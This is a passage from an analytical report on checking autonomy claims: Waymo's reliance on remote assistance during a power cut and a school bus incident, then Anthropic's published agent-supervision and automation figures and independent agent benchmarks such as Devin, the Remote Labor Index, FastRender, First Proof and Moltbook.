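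The videos fit at least three explanations. The software might have been unable to handle a dark traffic signal, the cars might have lost contact with the remote staff, or the staff might have had more requests than they could answer. Lost contact was a serious possibility because the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

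Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, supports the third. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that so many sent requests for human confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo had little reason to invent a dependence on remote staff, so this part of its account is credible. The post doesn't mention the mobile networks, though, or how many of the 7,000 crossings followed a remote answer.

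A backlog can form suddenly. Suppose 20 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, cars wait briefly and nobody on the street notices. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait two and a half minutes. The stalls therefore show that demand exceeded capacity that evening, but not how often cars request help on an ordinary day.

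Waymo later disclosed 1,593 stoppages. If all of them happened at dark signals that the cars eventually crossed, long stops occurred at no more than about 23% of crossings. The share of crossings that involved a request could have been higher, since a request answered promptly would not have caused a long stop. The share of cars stuck waiting for an answer could have been lower, since some robotaxis were blocking others, as Stanford CIS pointed out. One unanswered request could therefore hold up several cars.

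Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was small, and that it was now giving its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark signals more decisively. If the change works, the next large power cut should produce fewer stalls. But putting more agents on duty would also reduce stalls, and a bystander couldn't tell which change was responsible.

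### A wrong answer at a school bus

The best-documented case of remote advice going wrong comes from cameras on a school bus. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, is examining it as case HWY26FH007. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, gives this sequence for the morning of January 12, 2026, in Austin:

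1. A school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended.
2. A Waymo with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then passed the bus.
3. The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance asking, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. After another car had passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
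5. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

Nobody was hurt. The car had stopped correctly by itself, then broke the law after a person gave it the wrong answer. Human help can therefore make a system perform worse, and an auditor who assumes that every remote session helps the car would misread this one.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US driver's licence or had a slow connection. Neither is a likely explanation, because the agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and Waymo's usual delay from its US centres is too short to matter when the bus and the car are both stationary. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its final report is likely to take 12 to 24 months, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

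The incident also tests the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo said only that its system "can also reject" suggestions, which does not mean it always will. One failure is therefore consistent with Waymo's statement, but not with the broader assurance that Markey's office attributes to all seven companies.

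This kind of failure is also hard to prevent with a check inside the car. If an assistant suggests a path through a parked lorry, the car's sensors detect the lorry and the system can reject the path. But this car requested help because it had not determined whether the signals were active, so it had little to check the answer against. Other systems face the same problem, because they tend to request advice when they lack the information needed to check it.

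Waymo could reply that the car could still brake for a child. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it similarly said of earlier incidents that its sensors for avoiding people remained fully functional as its cars passed school buses. The assurance is more believable if it covers only advice that would cause an imminent collision. Passing a stopped school bus is illegal because a child may step out too late for anyone to brake.

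Waymo traced those earlier incidents to a different cause, an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predicted the movements of others. Some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software wrongly classified them as blocking it. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this between September 25 and November 14, 2025, and finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on November 17.

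The two faults look the same in footage from a camera on the bus, because in both the car stops and then drives on too early. The software made the mistake alone in the autumn, while in January the mistake came from a person. Only the company's logs can show which of these happened.

Regulators now face the same problem with many more cases. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six. NHTSA intends to determine the cause of the later incidents, which could be more faulty software, more wrong answers, or both.

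St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reported Waymo's statement that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. The first event that Waymo linked to the 2025 software fault, for example, led to no citation.

### How many trips an observer needs

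Suppose people help on a share *p* of trips, and an observer on a helped trip notices the help with probability *s*. Each trip then has a chance *ps* of revealing it. If trips are independent, the chance of noticing nothing in *n* trips is (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence of noticing help at least once, the observer needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

(1 − *ps*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − *ps*) is close to −*ps* when *ps* is small, gives

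*n* ≈ 3 ÷ (*p* × *s*)

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

| Share of trips with help | Trips needed if help is always visible | If observers notice one case in ten | If they notice one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

Riders almost always notice an employee in the next seat, so *s* is close to 1, and 170 rides were enough to establish that monitors had become rare or absent in Austin. The same rides are almost useless for measuring remote help. If riders notice one remote session in ten, 170 rides without a noticed session are consistent with remote help on up to about 18% of trips. If they notice one in 100, the rides set no upper limit.

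Riders can also mistake an ordinary pause for help. If help occurs on one trip in 1,000 and is always visible, but riders make this mistake on one trip in 100, only about one report in 11 will be genuine.

The formula also assumes a random sample of all trips, which riders' videos are not. Tesla promoters filmed many of the first rides in June 2025, within a small part of Austin, and two of their livestreams covered trips of five and three minutes. Short trips in a few streets give a car fewer chances to need help. Viral clips are biased in the other direction, because people are more likely to share a video of a car hitting posts than one of an uneventful ride. Combining the two kinds of video doesn't cancel the biases, since nobody knows how strong either one is. The trips are not independent either, so 30 videos of the same commute mostly show how the car handles that one route.

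One clip can still be good evidence that an event has happened more than once. NHTSA opened its first school bus inquiry in October 2025 after a single media report of a Waymo passing a bus in Atlanta. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA inferred from the distance Waymo's cars had driven that similar incidents were likely. If cameras catch one event in 20, a single video suggests around 20 events, though an estimate from one observation could be far off.

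A proper sample would use random pickup points, destinations and times, including nights and bad weather. Thirty people taking ten rides a day could complete 3,000 trips in ten days, for about $30,000 if a ride costs $10. They would need ordinary customer accounts, so that the company could not give them special treatment, as Nate allegedly did for potential investors. If riders noticed only one remote session in ten, the same test would take 30,000 rides and cost $300,000. The observers would first have to find out what a remote session looks like from the back seat, which would be harder than the sampling.

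## What developers report about their agents' autonomy

A robotaxi passenger can rarely tell when a remote employee is helping the car. The developer of a software agent can count human help more easily, because the requests, approvals and interruptions pass through its product. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has published several such counts. It has also reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code and "led" 26% of its research and development, but neither figure means that Claude worked without supervision.

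### Where a person enters the work

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent to repair a faulty checkout page. She can contribute at six points:

- Setting the goal. She might write "fix the checkout", or name the file, the fault and the repair she wants.
- Approving actions. The agent waits for her permission before it changes a file or runs a command.
- Correcting. She sees the agent editing the wrong file and redirects it.
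- Restarting. She throws the attempt away, rewrites her instructions and begins again.
- Choosing. She starts five runs and keeps the best one.
- Editing. She repairs the last few lines herself.

When a person runs an agent several times and picks the run that worked, the picking is easy to overlook. If each run has a 30% chance of working, at least one of five will work 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). A log of those runs might contain no interruptions, even though most of them failed and a person had to find the one that didn't. A detailed goal also hides human work, because the programmer has diagnosed the problem before the agent starts.

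### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It sorts agents into five levels by the user's role and illustrates each level with the same example, a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | In the example |
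|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work | The user researches the subject, and the agent suggests searches and summarizes reports |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The user analyses the data while the agent reads the reports |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but may be unable to take over | The agent asks which literature to explore further |
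| 4 | Approver | Unblocks the agent and signs off important actions | The agent picks a format for the report and asks for confirmation |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off-switch | The agent delivers a finished report |

The same model could work at any of these levels. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, so an excellent agent that must ask before every action has little autonomy, while a crude one that does arithmetic in the background all day has a lot. SAE's driving levels also depend on the designer's intentions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five roles to rate companies' in-house agents, cites the SAE levels as proof that such a scale can be a basis for regulation.

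But the same level number means different things on the SAE scale and the scale of Feng and colleagues. SAE separates Level 3 from Level 4 by who brings the car to safety when the system fails. Most software agents can simply stop, so this hardly distinguishes them, though an agent halfway through moving a company's database is an exception. SAE Level 5 means a car can drive itself in any conditions a human driver could manage, while a Level 5 agent on the other scale might do one small job in a sealed test environment, as long as its user has no part in it.

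The role names can mislead too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, also covers an older scale by Morris and colleagues that names the AI's role instead of the user's. On that scale, the AI is a consultant at Level 2 and a collaborator at Level 3, the reverse of the order above.

The main weakness of the five roles for checking a public claim is that they cover only the user, meaning whoever makes the initial request. Nate's customers tapped once and waited for their shoes, so they would be approvers at most. Contractors allegedly typed in the orders, but the roles don't cover them because they worked for the developer. The user can also be another AI agent, so two agents that constantly consult each other would count as collaborating with a "user" even if no person had looked at their work for a week.

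### Anthropic's usage study

The most detailed public figures on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The researchers studied Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where they could follow whole sessions. They also studied a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message.

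| Measure | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Typical stretch of uninterrupted work | Claude Code turns | About 45 seconds (median) |
| Very long stretches | The top one in 1,000 turns | From under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months |
| User lets every action through automatically | Claude Code sessions | About 20% for newer users, over 40% by a user's 750th session |
| User interrupts | Claude Code turns | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
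| Staff intervene, at Anthropic only | Average per session | From 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 |
| A person is involved in some way | Customers' tool calls | 73% |

A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The study featured the 45-minute figure most prominently, but it describes one turn in 1,000, and the median barely changed. Turn length is also an ambiguous sign of autonomy, because a faster model would seem less autonomous when it finished the same job sooner, while a slow or stuck one would seem more autonomous. Anthropic acknowledged that turn length is an imperfect proxy and that the longest turns had become somewhat shorter since mid-January.

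Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. Anthropic's plausible explanation is that they stop checking each step in advance and watch for problems instead. They may also be attempting harder tasks, and because Claude Code asks for approval by default, some new users may not have changed the setting. A user who turns on automatic approval may still be watching the screen.

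The interruption rates look low because they are measured per turn. If interruptions are independent, a 5% rate gives a 40% chance of at least one interruption in a ten-turn session, and a 9% rate gives a 61% chance. Claude Code also stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it, so counting only interruptions would miss more than half of the pauses in its work.

Users also interrupt Claude for reasons other than stopping a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Senator Markey wanted this kind of breakdown from robotaxi companies.

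Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. It also cites a controlled test by the evaluation group METR, in which a Claude model had a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. An agent might do such a task in 40 minutes, so comparing METR's figure with turn lengths does not establish that models could handle more autonomy than they get. Anthropic itself warns that the two measures are not directly comparable.

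### What the 73% leaves out

The figures for customers' agents are less reliable because Anthropic, which couldn't read the conversations for privacy reasons, had Claude classify them. Claude judged that people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Researchers checked the classifications and found that when Claude said nobody was involved, it was nearly always right, but that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates of human involvement upper bounds.

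These figures are upper bounds only on the human involvement that Claude could detect. A customer's employee might use a separate program to review everything the agent produces, and Anthropic would have no record of it. The two errors bias the figures in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

Counting tool calls also gives long tasks more weight. Suppose an agent does ten tasks of five calls each with a person involved, then one task of 150 calls with no one involved. People are involved in 25% of the calls but 91% of the tasks. Software engineering, where long strings of file edits are common, made up nearly half of Anthropic's sample.

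Later studies have broadened the evidence, but they still cover only Anthropic's products. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In August 2026, three outside research groups, including teams at Stanford and Oxford, reported on roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) says that more than half of these involved people delegating consequential tasks. This finding concerns the importance of the tasks more than how closely people supervised them, since people can delegate an important task and still check the work. Without matching figures from other developers, it is hard to know whether Claude's users are typical.

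### Over 90% of the code

Before its planned stock market listing, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. LeMagIT's headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), misstates this as 90% of Claude's own code, which is a different body of code.

The choice of denominator had already caused confusion in June, when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. The Next Web covered the document in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder put the figure at over 90%. According to Tokenfeed, an AI news site, Claude wrote over 80% of production code, and over 90% once scripts and experimental work were included. A script that a researcher runs once and deletes can therefore raise the share.

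The share of code credited to Claude also depends on whether a company counts lines or changes. If Claude writes 60 changes averaging 300 lines and people write 40 averaging 50 lines, Claude has written 90% of the lines but 60% of the changes. A company also needs a rule for counting lines that Claude drafted and an engineer then rewrote.

Publishing such a number in a securities filing is more serious than publishing it in a blog post. The SEC took action against Presto, for example, over false claims about order taking in its filings. But the SEC has not verified the figure for readers. The cover of Anthropic's *S-1/A-1*, the amended filing of November 2, carries the standard notice that the SEC has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy.

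Humans still play a substantial role behind the 90% figure. Engineers review the code, and The Decoder reports that this review has become the bottleneck. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, but the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

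Both can be true. Suppose writing code once took 40% of a researcher's time, and Claude now does 90% of that work instantly. The remaining work takes 64% of the original time, so the researcher is about 1.6 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.64). The real gain could be smaller, because people ask for more code when it takes less effort to produce. An October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made this argument and included a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

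### "Led" 26% of research and development

The second figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It is more informative about how work gets done, but it depends on much more judgement.

Anthropic borrowed its scale from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks involved in building AI and rates how far AI has automated each. The ratings run from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs".

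IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic applied the scale:

1. It drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. One Claude model investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
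4. A separate Claude model assigned the rating.

By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

IT之家's comparison of Epoch's scale to the levels of automated driving invites a serious misreading. A task at Level 4 on Epoch's scale has a supervisor by definition, which makes it closer to SAE Level 2 (driver assistance) than to SAE Level 4, where the car needs no supervision.

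The 26% also depends on where the grader draws the line just above 3. Since over 90% of the work was rated 3 or above, at least 64% was rated 3. If the grader had rated one in ten of the tasks that belonged at 3 too high, the true figure would be about 19%. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". In the earlier usage study, Claude's known error was to see too much human involvement, which would lower the rating, though Claude might also overrate its own autonomy. Having people who did the tasks regrade a sample would be more convincing than guessing the direction of the error.

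Anthropic's figure is a share of task types, not of hours or importance. It can only reflect work that somebody wrote down. A meeting that kills a bad project may leave one line in Slack, while 50 routine experiments leave 50 records.

| | Over 90% | 26% |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Claude wrote the code | Claude completed most of the task from a high-level request |
| Denominator | Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026 | Its measured AI research and development work in August 2026 |
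| Who graded it | Anthropic, presumably from its code records | Claude |
| What people did | Directed the work and reviewed the code | Supervised, corrected and approved |

### Authorship, leadership and lack of supervision

The checkout repair shows why these have to be separate quantities. If the programmer dictates all the changes and the agent types them in, the agent wrote all the code but did not lead the task. If she describes the fault, the agent finds and fixes it, and she reads every line before release, the agent wrote the code and led the task under supervision. If an agent changes one line of an otherwise handwritten program and releases it overnight with nobody watching, it acted unsupervised but wrote almost none of the code.

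An autonomy claim is about the last of these. On Anthropic's own ratings, Claude's share of research and development at that level was zero.

A small human share of the work can also matter a great deal. The June report, in a passage quoted by the link blog skybrian-links, considers a case where setting the direction is less than a tenth of the work but takes up most of people's time. If people decide which experiments to run and Claude does the other 95% of the work, people still decide what the company builds.

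IT之家 reports that an automated monitor examined more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 actions. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes roughly 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to human reviewers. Software therefore does most of the company's central monitoring. The engineers who start the agents also watch them, but these counts don't include that monitoring.

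Outsiders have begun to check Anthropic's account of its automation, with mixed results. In May, METR (2026) gave little weight to a survey of Anthropic's staff about model use, citing the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR had much greater access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

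Readers can't fully retrace METR's reasoning. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Robotaxi companies also cite competition as a reason to withhold information, but in Anthropic's case, at least, an outside group has seen the evidence and can describe what is missing. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations lasting access to its systems and have them monitor figures such as the 26%.

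### The AI Agent Index

Anthropic's figures cover one developer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) compares 30 widely used agents across six categories: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. It draws on public information and correspondence with the developers, and reports that most of them share little about safety and evaluations.

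That method suits questions about design, such as whether an agent asks permission before it makes a purchase. It is less suited to finding out how often people step in, because only the developer has that number and an emailed answer is still an unverified claim. A blank entry may mean that the company never took the measurement or didn't answer the email, so it is not evidence of hidden workers.

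*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes another way to compare agents, which is to score their orchestration code (the program that connects the model to its tools) without running them. An inspector could find a step that always waits for human approval, and the developer couldn't plausibly deny it. But Feng and colleagues object that code can't capture how the agent and its user interact. The code may allow the agent to ask a question at every step, but only observing the agent in use will show whether it asks one per task or thirty.

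### What the logs record and what they miss

Usage logs from a product like Claude Code include uneventful sessions, whereas public data on robotaxis mostly cover crashes and breakdowns. The product's developer can therefore calculate a rate with a known denominator and break it down by task, user and date.

The disadvantage is that software work, unlike a robotaxi trip, has no clear endpoint. A programmer fixing a faulty checkout can stop using the product at any time and continue the work elsewhere.

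| Her contribution | What the agent's log contains |
|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Her instructions, but not the two hours she spent finding the fault |
| Approving actions | Each approval, but not whether she read what she approved |
| Correcting | Anything she types into the product |
| Restarting | A new session, which may look like a new task |
| Choosing the best run | All five runs, but perhaps not which one she kept |
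| Editing the result | Nothing, if she uses another program |

The gap is wider when another company builds the product. Anthropic has no reliable way to link its customers' separate requests into sessions, and it sees little of the customers' surrounding systems. If a shopping app built on Claude hired contractors to finish the orders its agent got wrong, Anthropic's records would show the agent making tool calls and then stopping, just as they would if the agent had succeeded.

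## What independent tests of agents have found

Outsiders rarely see a developer's usage logs, but they can give an agent a task, inspect its output, ask for a record of the human input, or look for signs of human involvement in its public behaviour. These tests show fairly well what agents can do alone, but they reveal much less about whether the products built on those agents run without people.

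### Twenty tasks for Devin

Cognition introduced its coding agent Devin in March 2024 as a fully autonomous software engineer. Staff at Answer.AI, an AI research company, spent a month giving it tasks from their own work and published the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025).

| Type of work | Tasks | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a new project | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
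| Research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 |

Devin succeeded on three of the 20 tasks, or 15%, but with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Cognition had reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in a benchmark of real software faults. The tasks were different, so the close match is partly luck. The trial casts more doubt on the phrase "fully autonomous software engineer" than on the company's figure.

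The testers chose the tasks and graded the results themselves, sometimes generously. They counted one set of research notes as a success even though its sample code did not quite work, because the user only wanted the general idea. Three of the failures involved nbdev, a programming tool that Answer.AI uses and that Devin could not figure out from the documentation. A team with more common tools might have had better results.

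The trial is most useful here as evidence about measuring human input. In one success, Devin moved data from one program to another in about an hour, after the user spent a few minutes clicking through menus to set up access. In one failure, a team member spent several hours trying to get a feature working with Devin, then wrote it himself in about 90 minutes. When the team unknowingly asked for something impossible, Devin kept trying for more than a day.

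A log of that last task might contain no interventions, which would make Devin look extremely autonomous even though it achieved nothing. Reports of an intervention rate therefore also need a completion rate. Otherwise, an agent can score well by failing without anyone intervening.

### The Remote Labor Index

Devin's results are nearly two years old and are of little use for judging current agents. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test, a benchmark of real freelance jobs that has run since October 2025. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work a paid professional delivered.

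The agent gets the brief and the files, works alone, and hands in a finished product. Human evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's work. The benchmark's "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent scored 2.5% at first. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 the best was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable.

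The 15.8% result reflects both the model and the setup it was tested in. The testers gave each agent a computer with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A separate AI critic reviewed the work and returned it for revision until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5, which costs more to run, and $50 for the others. The better setup therefore accounts for some of the rise from 2.5%, but the results do not show how much.

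The score has also changed slightly. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gave it as 16.1% and explained that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects is 35 successes. The later figure of 15.8% is consistent with the testers finishing the other 22 projects and Fable 5 passing three of them, for 38 successes out of 240.

People did none of the work in this test, but they were essential for grading it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, for which it gave roughly the right total. On newer models it was far too generous:

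| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be rendered from was crude and untextured. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice. This is a reason for caution about any autonomy figure that an AI grader produced, including Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development.

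Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that agents could fully replace freelancers. Freelancers also have to find clients, work out what they want and respond when they change their minds. The score can also understate how useful agents are, because the automation rate does not distinguish a failed project that needs ten minutes of repair from one that needs a complete restart.

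### Two-thirds of the job

Epoch AI, the research group whose automation scale Anthropic borrowed, has tested newer models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's grading scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November Epoch tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

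The two results are consistent because partial credit and acceptance are different measures. A draft article that meets eight of ten requirements scores 80%, but it is unpublishable if one of the two it misses is that the numbers are correct. The 65% figure is relevant to a claim that AI does most of a job, but a claim that AI does the job without people needs the stricter measure, acceptance, on which the best models of November 2026 still fell short at Epoch. The test had only 11 tasks, all from one employer, which also did the grading.

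### A browser written by agents

Testers can also start from the finished product. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, published an experiment in which hundreds of agents worked on one project at once and wrote over a million lines of code (Lin, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). The result was a web browser called FastRender. The headline of Goldman (2026), *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, described a week of work "with no human help". Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said more modestly that the browser "kind of works".

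According to a summary by Willison (2026), an independent developer, planning agents created tasks, other agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. The agents therefore supervised the work as well as doing the programming.

Cursor put FastRender's code online, so outsiders can test several parts of the story without asking the company:

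- Whether the browser works. Anyone can try to build it and open a few websites.
- How much of it is new. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, describes it as built from scratch, and a list of the existing components it relies on would show how literally to take that.
- Who submitted the changes. The project's history names an account for each one, though a person can submit work through an agent's account.

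The amount of code is also evidence that the agents wrote it alone, as Cursor claims. A careful reader might get through 500 lines an hour, so checking a million lines would take 2,000 hours, or 50 people working full time for a week. If the agents wrote the code in a week, people almost certainly did not review most of it, which is also a reason to doubt its quality.

Public code doesn't include the instructions people gave the agents or the earlier attempts they abandoned. Lin's article is largely about how his team learned to coordinate so many agents, so people were redesigning the system as they learned what worked. "No human help" could therefore describe the final run without being true of the whole project. Somebody would also have to do more work on a browser that "kind of works" before most people would use it.

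### Who had the idea for the proof

This problem is clearer with a mathematical proof. Experts can check that the proof is correct, but they can't tell from the finished text whether a mathematician supplied the key idea, discarded nine wrong attempts, or only typed in the question.

*First Proof*, by Abouzaid, Blumberg, Hairer and colleagues (2026), was an attempt to test whether AI systems can answer research questions "on their own, without an expert in the loop". The mathematicians took ten questions from their own research whose answers they had never published, so an AI system could not have found the answers on the internet. They also posted the answers online in encrypted form, which prevented them from changing the answers afterwards.

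This design rules out copying but not human help. In the first round, the organizers let anyone work on the questions for a week, enforced no rules and graded no solutions, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). A company could have had three mathematicians guiding its model all week, so a correct solution from that round shows only what a model could do with help from an unknown number of people.

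For the second batch, the organizers tested and graded four systems themselves. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were "harnesses", programs that direct publicly available models, from academic teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, UCLA, and Princeton. This tests autonomy much better because the companies and teams no longer run their own systems. A harness can still contain a lot of expertise, such as detailed instructions for checking a proof, but its makers have to write those instructions before they see the problems.

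Both rounds cover only the last stage of research, after somebody has found a good question and stated it precisely. Proving all ten statements would not show that a system could have chosen them itself.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) replaces the general claim that "AI can do research" with a template for specifying which AI tools can do which research tasks in which fields, at what expense, with how much human supervision, and with what success rate and quality. Two mathematicians can disagree about the general claim because they are assuming different levels of supervision.

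Google DeepMind has proposed that mathematical results carry a level of autonomy and a "human-AI interaction card" that documents how people and the AI worked together. The level makes results easy to compare, but the card is more useful to an investigator. Suppose one team gets a proof from a single prompt, and another gets one after a mathematician has rejected 40 wrong versions. Both teams could say that the AI wrote the whole proof. A card would show the difference if it listed the rejected versions as well as any hints.

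The card's weakness is that the team seeking credit fills it in. Attaching the full transcripts would help, but they would still omit in-person conversations.

### Posting times on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network that opened in January 2026 and was supposedly only for AI agents. Within days, its accounts were discussing their own consciousness and had founded a religion about crustaceans. Many people took this as a sign that machines were developing a society. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out which accounts were posting automatically and which had a person prompting them.

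Most agents on Moltbook run on a program called OpenClaw, which wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone should post at regular intervals, while a person would prompt it whenever he felt like it. He measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Two invented accounts show how it works:

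| Gaps between posts, in hours | Average gap | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8, 4.1, 3.9, 4.2 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 | 4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. The other 46,094 accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too rarely to classify.

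Irregular posting also has causes other than human intervention. An agent that wakes on a fixed schedule and posts with probability *q* each time has a coefficient of variation of √(1 − *q*). If it posts half the time, it scores 0.71, which is in the unclear range, even though no human has intervened. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to be classified as autonomous.

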